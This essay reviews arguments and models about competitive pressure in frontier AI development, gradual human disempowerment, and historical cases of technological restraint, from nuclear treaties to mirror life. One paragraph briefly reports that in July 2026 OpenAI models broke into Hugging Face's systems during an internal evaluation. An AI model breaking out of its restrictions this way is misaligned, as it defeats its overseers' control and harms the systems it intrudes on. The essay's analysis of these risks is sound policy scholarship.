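AI could remove governments' needs for their citizens one at a time. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies would have less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them. A government could also replace police officers, who can refuse to fire on a crowd, with machines built to obey. AI systems might write and interpret laws too complicated for people to understand. Elections could continue, but a government that ignored voters would risk much less. All this could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked.

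Kulveit and colleagues say that people might live comfortably but have little influence over what happens, or that AI systems might outbid them for land and energy until they could no longer afford to live. An obvious remedy, taxing AI companies and sharing the money, would make people depend on the state for their income just as the state stopped depending on them. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a plausible plan to prevent gradual disempowerment.

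Their main historical comparison is with rentier states, which live on oil or similar income and can ignore their citizens. The evidence is mixed. Norway discovered a large oilfield in 1969 and remained a democracy. A 2011 study by the political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods and found that oil did not generally make them more authoritarian, though other scholars disagree. Strong institutions may survive if they are in place before the money arrives. But even Norway needs Norwegian workers, soldiers and police, and no government has ever been able to do without people, so there is no historical example of how one would act.

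Retired people are an encouraging example. Democracies pay them pensions even though most no longer work, and politicians want their votes. But votes matter partly because officials and soldiers might refuse to help a government that cancelled an election, and AI could replace those officials and soldiers.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that these scenarios assume uninterrupted technological progress while people gradually lose power. That assumption is doubtful, because millions of workers who lost their jobs while they could still vote and strike might well interrupt that progress. Kulveit and colleagues reply that people may fail to act together. Economic growth could hide people's loss of influence, and companies that profit from AI could use their wealth to shape policy and public opinion.

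The mechanism that Kulveit and colleagues describe also depends on competition, in which institutions that keep people in charge are supposed to lose to those that don't. A common rule requiring human judges, soldiers and senior officials would remove that disadvantage among the countries that adopted it. If their account is right, people should demand such rules while governments still need people.

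### What would count against determinism

Barnett and colleagues claim that attempts to prevent a technology will fail if it offers quick and overwhelming advantages. If a critic names a technology that countries gave up, Barnett and colleagues can answer that its advantages were too small or that too little time has passed. To make a testable prediction, they would have to say in advance which technologies are tempting enough and how soon countries will build them.

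If several countries could build a technology that their own generals considered decisive, and none did so for decades, that would count heavily against the determinists. For AI, strong evidence against them would be ten years in which the United States and China both kept to a limit, inspectors confirmed it, and each country believed it could gain a large lead by cheating. Determinists would have a much better case if both countries trained forbidden models in secret, or if the limit collapsed as soon as training became cheaper.

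Hendrycks would have less reason to worry if strict AI agents steadily won customers from lax ones without help from the law. Gradual disempowerment would seem less likely if a government got most of its revenue from AI and replaced most of its officials with AI, but still changed its policies when voters demanded it.

A race between AI developers would be weaker evidence for determinism than it seems, because belief in inevitability could help cause the race. In the assurance game, two developers that both preferred restraint would still race if each believed that restraint was impossible. Dotson (2015) examines how social conditions lead people to think that certain technologies are unavoidable. *Jan Kulveit's Shortform* objects that Barnett and colleagues overlook the possibility that humanity could become better at acting together. Belief in inevitability can make this improvement harder.

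## How strong the pressure to race is

All the views so far assume that frontier AI developers are under real pressure to race. Other writers think the pressure comes largely from a mistake, and that governments and companies would slow down if they understood their own interests better. If these writers are right, better information might achieve more than a law or a treaty.

### The case that nobody can win

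In 2025 the White House published an AI plan called "Winning the Race". Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, object that a race needs a finish line. The first landing on the Moon settled the space race, but a country that gets ahead in military AI this year has to compete again next year. The leading country could make its lead permanent only by conquering its rival or crippling it so badly that it never did AI research again, and politicians who talk about winning rarely say they want that.

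The law professors Arbel and Tokson agree with Abiri that a lead is hard to keep because knowledge leaks. Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, and OpenAI, then a small laboratory, used it to overtake Google. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model designed to reason at length before answering. The company said little about its methods, but rivals now knew that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model of the same kind four months later. Knowledge of how to make stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines has leaked much more slowly, because making them depends on factories and practical skill, whereas AI research spreads through papers, products and people who change jobs.

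A commercial lead may not last either. Unlike a social network, a chatbot doesn't become more useful when a customer's friends use it, so customers can switch to a cheaper or better model.

The main difficulty for this argument is recursive self-improvement. If AI systems could design better ones, a lead of a few months might grow instead of shrinking. Arbel and Tokson reply that research usually brings diminishing returns, and that chips and electricity would limit the process. Even so, a country might need to be far ahead only briefly to disable a rival's defences. They doubt that AI could do this to China's nuclear weapons, many of which are not connected to networks. They make a stronger case that the leader would not gain a lasting commercial advantage than that it would not gain a brief military one.

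Leaks also shrink the leader's lead. A developer with a five-year lead can stop for a year to test its model and still be ahead, but one with a four-month lead could be overtaken. So although leaks make winning less valuable, they can also make it harder to slow down without losing the lead.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, start from the opposite assumption, that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. They argue that this would make a race extremely dangerous. A country that expected its rival to dominate it might attack first, and hurried developers would be more likely to lose control of their systems. Winning the race could also undermine liberal democracy. They assume that states put their own survival first, and conclude that states are in an assurance game.

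The game that states are playing depends on the size of both the prize and the danger. Suppose a state gets 3 if both sides are careful, nothing if there is a catastrophe, and 6 if it races alone and keeps control of its AI. Racing alone beats mutual care only if the chance of catastrophe is below 50 per cent. If leaks reduce the value of winning safely to 4, the limit falls to 25 per cent. An online essay, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, lets readers try this kind of calculation with their own estimates.

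The calculation is different if the rival is already racing, because the danger then exists whatever the first state does. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models a race in which a catastrophe ruins both sides, whoever causes it. Since each side faces the same ruin whether it wins or loses, the ruin doesn't affect its decision, and both may race even when they expect the race to do them more harm than good. This holds fully only if a side can't reduce the total danger by slowing down, so a state whose own project creates half of the danger still has some reason to stop it.

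The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the premise that AI poses an existential risk. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity, which factories took decades to use well. They expect organisations to adopt AI gradually and keep control of it, and they consider a catastrophic loss of control speculative. If they are right, competition would mostly produce ordinary safety problems, for which customers and regulators can punish companies. Self-driving cars fit this account. Uber gave up its self-driving unit less than three years after a fatal crash in 2018, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis after one of them dragged a pedestrian in 2023.

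Slow adoption protects less against accidents during development. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems during an internal evaluation. The incident was far from an existential catastrophe, but it shows that a system can escape its restrictions before customers have had a chance to judge it.

### Trading safety for speed

Formal models can show how much pressure follows from a given set of assumptions. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, is the best-known early example. In its model, several teams try to build the first powerful AI. Chance determines each team's skill, and each team chooses how much care to take, from 0 to 1. The team with the highest skill minus care wins, and its AI is safe with a probability equal to its care. A winning team with care of 0.7 therefore has a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster.

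Suppose a team's skill is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, no team knows its own skill or any rival's, and each team considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. Two teams then each choose care of 0.5, so the risk of disaster is 50 per cent. Five teams each choose 0.2, and the risk is 80 per cent. Taking slightly less care raises a team's chance of winning by the same amount whether there are two teams or five. But the added risk of disaster makes the team worse off only if it wins, which is less likely when there are more rivals.

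Information can increase the risk. If all teams know one another's skill, the leader can take only as much care as its lead allows. With two teams the lead averages one-third, and this knowledge raises the risk from 50 to 67 per cent. With five teams the lead averages one-sixth, and the risk rises from 80 to 83 per cent. The risk is highest when teams are close in skill, and ignorance reduces it because the teams don't know they are close.

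These results depend heavily on how hostile the teams are. Two teams with no information would take full care if each valued the other's safe victory half as much as its own. They would also take full care if skill varied twice as widely, because cutting corners would then decide fewer races. A government that considers a rival's safe AI almost as bad as extinction therefore creates much of the pressure to race.

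*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also finds that splitting an industry among more firms makes it more dangerous. In its model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety, and more competition shifts the industry's resources towards speed. Above a critical market size, firms keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. In some circumstances, mergers or a cautious public developer could reduce the danger. Encouraging mergers conflicts with the usual aim of competition law, and Buterin's objection to a single AI project applies to mergers too, since fewer developers would hold more power.

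### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) estimates how much competition speeds developers up. His model covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. There are three developers, each with its own compute, which doubles every six months. Each developer uses 5 per cent of its compute for safety research, chooses how much to use for capability research, and uses the rest to serve customers.

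More capability research ends the period sooner, but the developer then knows less about safety when it reaches each level of capability. A year of safety research lowers the later danger by about 64 per cent. A catastrophe at any developer destroys all three businesses.

Each developer has to decide whether another month of delay is worthwhile. Gan measures the benefit by the fall in cumulative hazard, which is nearly the same as the probability of catastrophe when the risk is small. Three things determine how large this benefit must be:

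1. **Impatience.** A developer prefers to receive its profits sooner, so a month must reduce the hazard by at least 0.25 percentage points. If a common rule moved all three developers together, this would be the only cost.
2. **The externality.** A developer acting alone counts only a third of the hazard its speed adds, because the other two developers bear the rest. It therefore needs three times the benefit, or 0.75 points.
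3. **The contest.** The prize for commercial leadership makes up half the industry's value, and a year's head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by 2.5. The fear of losing this prize adds another 7.5 points.

A racing developer therefore accepts a month's delay only if the delay reduces the hazard by about 8.3 points, 33 times the reduction the developers would require under a common rule.

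| Situation | Compute used for capability research | Length of the takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three developers, but speed does not affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two developers race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
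| Four developers race | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

The common rule is close to a halt. The period still ends after 69 months because compute has doubled more than eleven times by then, so 0.06 per cent of it is more than all the compute the developers had at the start. The chance of catastrophe under the rule is 5.8 per cent. It would be 4.1 per cent if every developer also had to use 25 per cent of its compute for safety. Without a common rule on speed, the same safety requirement would reduce the risk only from 75 to 53.6 per cent, because developers would use the remaining 75 per cent of their compute for capability research.

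Restraint by one developer achieves much less than the common rule. If only one developer adopts the rule's research share, its two rivals cut theirs only from 50 per cent to 35 per cent, and the risk falls to 57 per cent. This reduction is 27 per cent of what the common rule would achieve.

Publishing everything would work much better in the model. If every developer released its capability findings immediately, nobody could get ahead, so there would be no contest. Each developer's research would also move all three forward together, so each would take full account of the danger it added. They would choose the same pace as under the common rule, without needing it. The leaks that Arbel and Tokson describe have part of this effect, but a leak that takes four months still leaves the leader a head start. As Gan notes, foreign rivals would also read the findings. His model considers only loss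 of control, so it leaves out criminals who might misuse them.

None of these figures is a forecast. The 18 months and the 75 per cent come from a worked example by AI Futures Project. Gan also assumed that racing developers spend half their compute on capability research, and then chose the strength of the contest that would make them do so. The model therefore shows how strong the contest must be if developers are racing at that speed, but it can't show that they are racing.

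If the risk at full speed is 25 per cent instead of 75, a common rule reduces it to 3.8 per cent. The contest then explains less of the difference between racing and the common rule, 44 per cent instead of 65. (The two forces magnify each other, so these figures are averages over removing the contest first and removing it second.)

Gan's method fails if the risk at full speed is below about 11.8 per cent. Impatience and the externality alone would then make developers spend more than half their compute on capability research, so no contest, however weak, leads them to spend exactly half. Surveys put AI researchers' median estimate of the risk at 5 to 10 per cent, although those estimates do not assume development at full speed. The method also fails if the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months. With the original strength of contest, developers in a 12-month takeoff spend as much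 on capability research as the model allows.

A more basic assumption is that safety knowledge grows with time. If it didn't, a delay would only expose people to dangerous systems for longer, and even a common rule would not slow developers down. How much they should slow down therefore depends on how quickly safety research progresses, which nobody has measured well.

### When rivals can watch each other

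In Gan's model, each developer chooses one research share and keeps to it. In the model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can change speed at any moment and respond to each other. A safety threshold rises steadily, but more slowly than the firms can develop AI. Whenever the more advanced firm is above the threshold, a disaster could end both firms' profits. The firms can avoid this risk by pacing themselves to stay exactly on the threshold.

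Invented figures can illustrate the result. Suppose that a firm's progress at full speed raises its own profits by 40 per cent a year and lowers its rival's by 20 per cent. If both firms race, the profits of each grow by 20 per cent a year. Safety advances at half of full speed, so if both firms pace, their profits grow by 10 per cent a year. For simplicity, suppose also that the yearly risk is the same however far the firms are above the threshold.

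- If the risk is below 10 per cent a year, both firms prefer racing together to pacing together, because racing adds 10 percentage points of growth and costs less than that in risk.
- If the risk is between 10 and 20 per cent, both firms prefer pacing, but both racing and pacing are stable. A firm whose rival always races would lose 20 points of its own growth by slowing to the threshold, so it races too.
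- If the risk is above 20 per cent, constant racing is no longer stable. Even against a rival that always races, the leader gains by slowing down for a while.

The middle range is an assurance game. In the lowest range, the firms want to race, so it is neither an assurance game nor a prisoner's dilemma. The public may still object strongly, since these firms count only their own lost profits as the cost of a disaster. An agreement between the firms would not help, and only a government or some other outsider could make them slow down.

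The prisoner's dilemma appears when firms can hide their progress, because a firm that secretly races builds a lead before its rival can respond. At a risk of 15 per cent a year, Fudenberg and Koh's formula implies that the firms can sustain pacing if progress stays hidden for no more than about three years. At 11 per cent, the limit is about six months. If progress stays hidden for longer, both firms still prefer mutual pacing, but neither can rely on it. Evaluators who work inside companies could shorten the time that progress stays hidden and turn the dilemma back into an assurance game.

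This seems to contradict Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, who found that information makes a race more dangerous. In their model each team chooses only once, so a team that learns its rival is close can respond only by taking less care. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that sees its rival speed up can speed up too, and the prospect of this response discourages cheating. Transparency therefore helps most when developers can still change course, and could do harm near the end of a race, when they no longer can.

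Firms must also start pacing early enough. At a risk of 15 per cent a year, two evenly matched firms that are already above the safety threshold will pause rather than keep racing only if safety can catch up within about a year.

Fudenberg and Koh find that firms will not race constantly if the danger is great enough, whereas Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that firms may race even when success has a negative expected value. The results probably differ partly because a leader in Fudenberg and Koh's model can remove all the danger for a time by slowing down, while a firm that slows down in a crowded industry still faces the danger from all the others. Frontier AI has more than two developers but not many, so neither model clearly fits it better.

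### How people behave in a race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people respond to such a race. The 338 participants competed in pairs. In each round, each participant chose Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them forward one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Each Unsafe choice also raised the chance that the participant would suffer a setback after winning or tying the race. The maximum chance was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each additional round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last.

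Fernández Domingos and Han had registered two main hypotheses in advance, and the data supported neither. Participants who faced a maximum risk of 90 per cent chose Unsafe about as often as those who faced 60 per cent. Participants' willingness to take risks, measured in a separate test, did not predict their choices either.

The paper's title is stronger than its evidence, because the result about falling behind comes from a later, exploratory analysis and is weak. The clearest pattern in that analysis was that the odds of choosing Unsafe were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high after the opponent had just chosen it. Position in the race had a weaker effect. After a round in which both participants chose Safe, being one step further behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 34 per cent in one version of the analysis and 27 per cent in another. Only the first figure was statistically significant,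 and only narrowly (p = 0.048, against 0.113). If the participant had just chosen Unsafe, being further behind slightly lowered the estimated odds of choosing it again.

The experiment also leaves out two things that matter for existential risk. A setback hurt only the person who had taken the risk, not rivals or bystanders. And all participants were in a race, so the experiment can't show how much more carefully they would have behaved without one. Still, it suggests that people in a competition may pay more attention to their opponent's actions than to the size of the danger.

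The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues thought pragmatic safety measures would more than halve the chance of a catastrophe from competitive dynamics by 2030, which counts somewhat against the view that nothing can restrain a race. They put the chance of catastrophe from five other risks, including dangerous capabilities and the concentration of power, above 10 per cent even with such measures. However, the survey described the measures only as "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts", so some experts may have imagined a binding treaty and others a few voluntary tests.

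Competitive dynamics was not among the five most common answers when Saeri and colleagues asked all the experts to name their three greatest concerns. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, with 26.8 per cent. Competition may have ranked lower because it works through other dangers. Experts often mentioned race pressure when explaining why the most severe risks were likely.

### Telling a trap from an assurance game

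The clearest test of whether developers are in an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma would be to give one of them reliable proof that its rival had slowed down, without penalizing it for going faster. In an assurance game the developer would slow down too, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma it would use the opportunity to get ahead. Nobody can run this test on frontier developers yet because there is no way to provide that proof.

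A developer's public behaviour is weaker evidence of its preferences than what it does in secret. Even a developer in a prisoner's dilemma might slow down for a time because it expects its rival to retaliate if it doesn't. If evaluators with full access found that a company kept to the agreed pace even in projects its rivals could not see, the company probably prefers mutual restraint. If it slowed only its public releases and kept training stronger models internally, it is more likely in a prisoner's dilemma, and an agreement would need penalties as well as inspections.

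A developer's call for regulation doesn't show which of the two games it is in, since developers in both would benefit from a binding common rule. Mowshowitz's question to Amodei about a pause that includes everyone is more useful, because a developer that refused to slow down even if all its rivals were bound to do the same would be in neither game. It would want to race, as the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model do when the risk to them is low, and its conflict would be with the public.

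Companies and governments may also have different reasons to race. A company may care mostly about customers while its government cares about weapons, so an arrangement that reassures the company may not reassure the government.

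## Whether tempting technologies have been restrained before

Determinists expect governments and companies to build anything that offers a large, quick advantage, however dangerous. Quillette adds that no set of rules has ever completely contained a powerful technology. But as Grace argues in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), people hold back from valuable technologies all the time. Quillette's claim and Grace's can both be true, because a rule that some people break may still delay a technology for decades.

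A technology that nobody wanted is poor evidence for either side. The *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* at AI Impacts, a research group Grace co-founded, collects better cases, in which someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but gave it up because it would harm others. Frontier AI developers face a similar choice, since most of the danger they create falls on other people.

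### Valuable technologies that people gave up

Grace's own list includes fracking, genetically modified food, nuclear energy, human cloning and medical research. American regulators barred human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Grace thinks economic forces are weaker than people assume even when nobody objects to an invention. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious attempt to turn it into a drug until 1939, at a time when bacterial infections killed about 300,000 Americans a year. The delay came from neglect rather than restraint, but it is evidence against the idea that useful inventions arrive as soon as they are possible.

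AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three cases the group has investigated closely, and Korzekwa's (2023) *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* draws lessons from them.

The first is geoengineering, which would cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. Korzekwa estimates that it would cost $1 billion to $10 billion a year and prevent damage worth about a thousand times that. No country does it, and climate scientists and activists have stopped even small experiments. Such a norm can weaken quickly, however. After the prominent climate scientist Paul Crutzen wrote about the idea in 2006, the number of papers on it rose more than twentyfold in two years.

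Nuclear power faced legal restrictions as well as disapproval. Italy banned it, and American safety rules made new plants about ten times as expensive. Because companies built fewer plants, they also learned less about building them cheaply.

In the third case, the human challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Such trials might have brought Covid vaccines forward by more than a month, but nobody ran one until regulators had approved several vaccines by the usual route. Korzekwa thinks regulators are cautious partly because people blame them for approving something harmful but rarely for blocking something good. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* adds that Russia and China relaxed their rules and approved vaccines first, but their vaccines were less effective than Western ones. This is a mildly encouraging precedent for careful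 countries, though Russia's own trial reported 91.6 per cent effectiveness, a figure some outside scientists questioned.

Trillions of dollars were at stake in two of these cases, but Korzekwa doubts that any one company or government could have collected much of that. He calls this the biggest reason to doubt that the cases show strong resistance to temptation. A country that cooled the planet would share the benefit with every other country, and Pfizer might have earned little more by finishing its vaccine two months sooner. An AI developer, by contrast, can charge for a better model as soon as it is ready.

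### Nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons are a harder test, because the country that builds them gets the benefit. As a presidential candidate in 1960, John F. Kennedy warned that 10, 15 or 20 countries could have them by the end of 1964, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *JFK on Nuclear Weapons and Non-Proliferation* (2003). In 1963 he spoke of 15 to 25 countries by the 1970s. *Predicting Nuclear Proliferation* (Lavoy, 2004) traces the second forecast to a secret study by the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, which named eight countries that might acquire the bomb by 1973. Only China and Israel did. India tested a device in 1974, and South Africa built six bombs and later dismantled them. Sweden, Australia, Japan and West Germany never built any.

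Nine countries now have nuclear weapons, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026). Yusuf (2016) remarks that few subjects in international security have been studied as closely and forecast as badly as the spread of these weapons. In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), Matthijs Maas counts 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states began or considered, most of which they abandoned. Ten countries, the current nine and South Africa, built their own weapons, so about a quarter to a third of these programmes produced a bomb.

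The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, recognises five nuclear-armed states. Every other member promises not to build the bomb and lets the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect its nuclear material. According to CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, no country has built nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its inspections. North Korea withdrew three years before its first test in 2006.

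Inspectors have missed a lot, though. In 1991 American and allied forces found a secret nuclear programme in Iraq that may have been less than a year from testing a bomb. The International Atomic Energy Agency then began to look for hidden sites as well as checking the declared ones, but it largely missed a Syrian facility that Israel bombed in 2007.

Sceptics reply that countries join the treaty because they don't want the bomb anyway. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* reports that six of thirteen studies linked membership to less proliferation, while the other seven found mixed results or no significant link. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu later compared members with similar countries outside the treaty. They put the chance of pursuing a bomb in any year at 1.14 per cent for members and 6.65 per cent for the others. If those chances held for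 twenty years, about 20 per cent of members and 75 per cent of non-members would pursue a bomb at some point. Governments hide how much they want a bomb, so Fuhrmann and Lupu could not fully correct for differences in that desire, and the treaty's real effect may be smaller.

The United States also went to great lengths to slow, halt and reverse the spread of the bomb, as Gavin describes in *Strategies of Inhibition* (2015). It promised to defend its allies, which gave them a substitute for weapons of their own. Bleek and Lorber (2013), in *Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation*, find that such promises significantly reduce an ally's interest in the bomb. According to *How Credible Nuclear Security Guarantees Backfire*, however, an ally may fear that its protector will drag it into a nuclear war, and arm itself to become more independent. Some countries found the bomb too expensive.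 A former US Air Force secretary, cited in Air & Space Forces Magazine, believed that cost ended the Swedish and Swiss programmes at an early stage.

The superpowers could protect or threaten most of the countries that held back from building nuclear weapons. The superpowers themselves had built about 70,000 warheads by the mid-1980s. They later agreed to large cuts, but neither gave up the bomb. A limit on frontier AI would have to bind the United States and China, so the superpowers' treaties with each other are a closer precedent than their success in restraining smaller countries.

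The system for limiting nuclear weapons is now weaker. Anderson (2023) judges that American policies against the spread of nuclear weapons worked collectively, but that their foundations are eroding. The last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals expired in February 2026, and in May the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended their third review conference in a row without an agreed document, SIPRI notes. Inspectors have had no access to Iran's key nuclear sites since Israel and the United States bombed some of them in June 2025, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. They cannot account for about 440 kilograms of uranium that Iran had enriched most of the way to weapons grade. In declassified estimates held at the National Security Archive, American analysts concluded decades ago that agreements could restrain nuclear programmes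 but not stop a determined government.

### A treaty without inspectors

Richard Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, before any treaty required it. Biological weapons act slowly, depend on the weather and can infect the attacker's own troops. The United States already had nuclear weapons and had good reason to discourage a cheap weapon that poorer countries could copy. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but its members created no inspectorate.

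The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention but secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. It hid much of the work in Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation, and employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments were suspicious but lacked proof until a senior scientist defected in 1989. Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme in 1992.

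Someone who judged the Biological Weapons Convention by its public record in 1985 might have called it a success. A laboratory that makes vaccines can look much like one that makes weapons, which is one reason the United States rejected a draft inspection system in 2001. Inspectors of AI laboratories would have similar trouble telling safety research from capability research.

Yet the Soviet Union seems to have gained little by cheating. The United States did not restart its own programme, and it lost no war because of the Soviet one. Taboos work best on weapons that military leaders don't much want. Anders Sandberg, who worked on differential technology development with Sandbrink and colleagues, thinks a strong taboo and broad political agreement have helped keep biological weapons from spreading, though he expects the danger to grow.

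### Seven months at Asilomar

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues publicly asked scientists around the world to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. They feared, for example, that a common gut bacterium might acquire genes that cause cancer. Scientists appear to have complied almost everywhere. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter containment for more dangerous experiments. The next year the US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines for the researchers it funded. It relaxed them within a few years, as experiments found little danger.

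The pause was easy to keep because few laboratories could do the work, they depended on public grants and on one another's good opinion, and they had to wait only about seven months. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* argues that scientific rivals may restrain themselves but commercial rivals rarely do. Its example is Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max under pressure to catch up with Airbus. Biologists had hardly begun to found companies in 1974, and Genentech, which made the first human insulin from engineered bacteria, was founded in 1976. Asilomar is therefore a fair precedent for a short delay while scientists work out safety rules, but it offers little evidence of whether companies would accept a long one.

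### Replacing the chemicals that destroy ozone

Competing companies gave up chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), cheap chemicals they had used in refrigerators, foam and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would destroy the ozone that protects life from ultraviolet light. The United States banned them in most spray cans in 1978. Scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol two years later. Every country in the United Nations has since joined, and the world has stopped making almost all the chemicals the treaty controls.

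The protocol set a common rule and gave countries incentives to join. Members restricted trade in CFCs with non-members, so a country could not profit much by staying out, and from 1990 rich members helped poorer ones pay for the change. DuPont, the largest producer, had begun to support international limits in 1986. It hoped to sell substitutes, and it preferred a rule for all producers to an American law that bound only some of them.

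However, the temptation to keep using CFCs was small. The law professor Cass Sunstein, in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), cites official American estimates that the controls would cost the country about $21 billion and bring it more than $1 trillion in benefits even if no other country acted, mainly by preventing skin cancer. Restricting CFCs was therefore the better choice for the United States whatever its rivals did, whereas a developer in a prisoner's dilemma always does better for itself by taking less care.

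Other countries could also detect cheating. In 2018 scientists found that the amount of CFC-11, a banned chemical, in the atmosphere was falling more slowly than it should have under the ban. Measurements in South Korea and Japan traced much of the new pollution to eastern China, and emissions dropped again soon afterwards. A secret AI training run releases no such chemical for other countries to measure.

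### Cloned and edited children

In 1997, scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, which suggested that people could one day clone humans. Most countries condemned or banned human cloning. Sandberg thinks this restriction succeeded simply because very few people want a clone. The American case supports his view, since Congress has never passed a general ban on reproductive cloning, yet nobody has credibly claimed to have cloned a person there.

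Editing the genes of embryos could be more tempting, because parents might want healthier or more able children. In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose DNA he had altered to make them resistant to HIV. Their father had the virus, but doctors already had safer ways to prevent him from passing it on. Scientists almost unanimously condemned the experiment. In December 2019 a Chinese court found that He and two colleagues had forged ethical approval and practised medicine illegally. It sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, then about $430,000. By then a third edited child had been born. China later made it a specific crime to implant an edited or cloned embryo.

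Grace points out that countries barely pursue human genetic enhancement, even though it could make them more competitive, and that they came to hold back without an explicit agreement. Barnett and colleagues answer that the advantage would take decades to appear. The restraint may also be weakening. In 2025 an American start-up called Preventive announced it had raised $30 million to study embryo editing, although Congress bars the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo.

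The law did not prevent He Jiankui's offence, but his punishment probably discouraged imitators. The world could tolerate a punishment that came after the offence because he had endangered only a few children. If one experiment could cause an existential catastrophe, a court would have to stop the first person to attempt it rather than punish them afterwards.

### Mirror life

Biologists have tried to restrain the development of mirror life. Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two forms that are mirror images, like left and right hands, and all known organisms build their proteins and DNA from the same forms. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite ones. Immune systems recognise germs largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might not detect it, and the viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect it. It might therefore spread through the environment and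 kill people, animals and plants on a huge scale.

In December 2024, 38 scientists described this danger in *Confronting Risks of Mirror Life*, published in *Science*. They thought building a mirror bacterium would take at least a decade. They recommended that, unless new evidence showed it to be safe, nobody try and funders refuse to pay for it. One of them, Kate Adamala, had worked towards making a mirror cell herself but had stopped.

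Scientists discussed the proposal at meetings in Paris and Manchester in 2025. Few defended making a mirror bacterium, but participants disagreed about how far short of that research should stop. Mirror molecules could make long-lasting drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, and chemists can produce many of them without a living mirror cell. A mirror ribosome, the part of a cell that assembles proteins, would make production much easier but would be a large step towards a mirror organism. Ting Zhu, a Chinese biologist who builds mirror-image molecules, has argued against halting that kind of research. In January 2026 the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* named mirror life among the dangers it considered when setting its Doomsday Clock, and observed that governments had no plan for it.

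The restraint so far consists of promises by scientists and funders. These promises are easy to keep while nobody has a mirror bacterium to sell. Collingridge thought people could rarely foresee a technology's harm while it was still easy to control. Mirror life may be an exception, because biologists could work out the danger from what they already knew about immunity. AI researchers also warned about superintelligence before anyone knew how to build it, but by the time governments listened, the companies working towards it were worth trillions of dollars.

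### Counting the wrong cases

Lists of abandoned technologies can make restraint look easier than it is. Maas has collected about 160 candidate cases, many of which still need investigation. Some of the inventions may have been abandoned because they were bad. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars to buyers who considered petrol engines more masculine, but their batteries were also heavy and gave a short range. Edward Teller proposed a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, far more than any obvious target would have required. If nine in ten of the 160 cases were like this, only 16 would remain, and determinists could still ask whether any of those offered a quick and decisive advantage.

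Secret programmes add to the error. A list compiled in 1985 of countries that had given up biological weapons would have included the Soviet Union, which was still running a programme in secret. Nobody knows how many similar mistakes today's lists contain.

Maas thinks the more common error is to overlook cases of restraint. Historians write about the weapons that armies built, while a cancelled project leaves only a few documents in an archive. People who find those documents tend to assume that the weapon would never have worked. This is a good reason to think that restraint happens more often than most people realise, but it doesn't show that restraint is common when the stakes are highest, which is what matters for AI.

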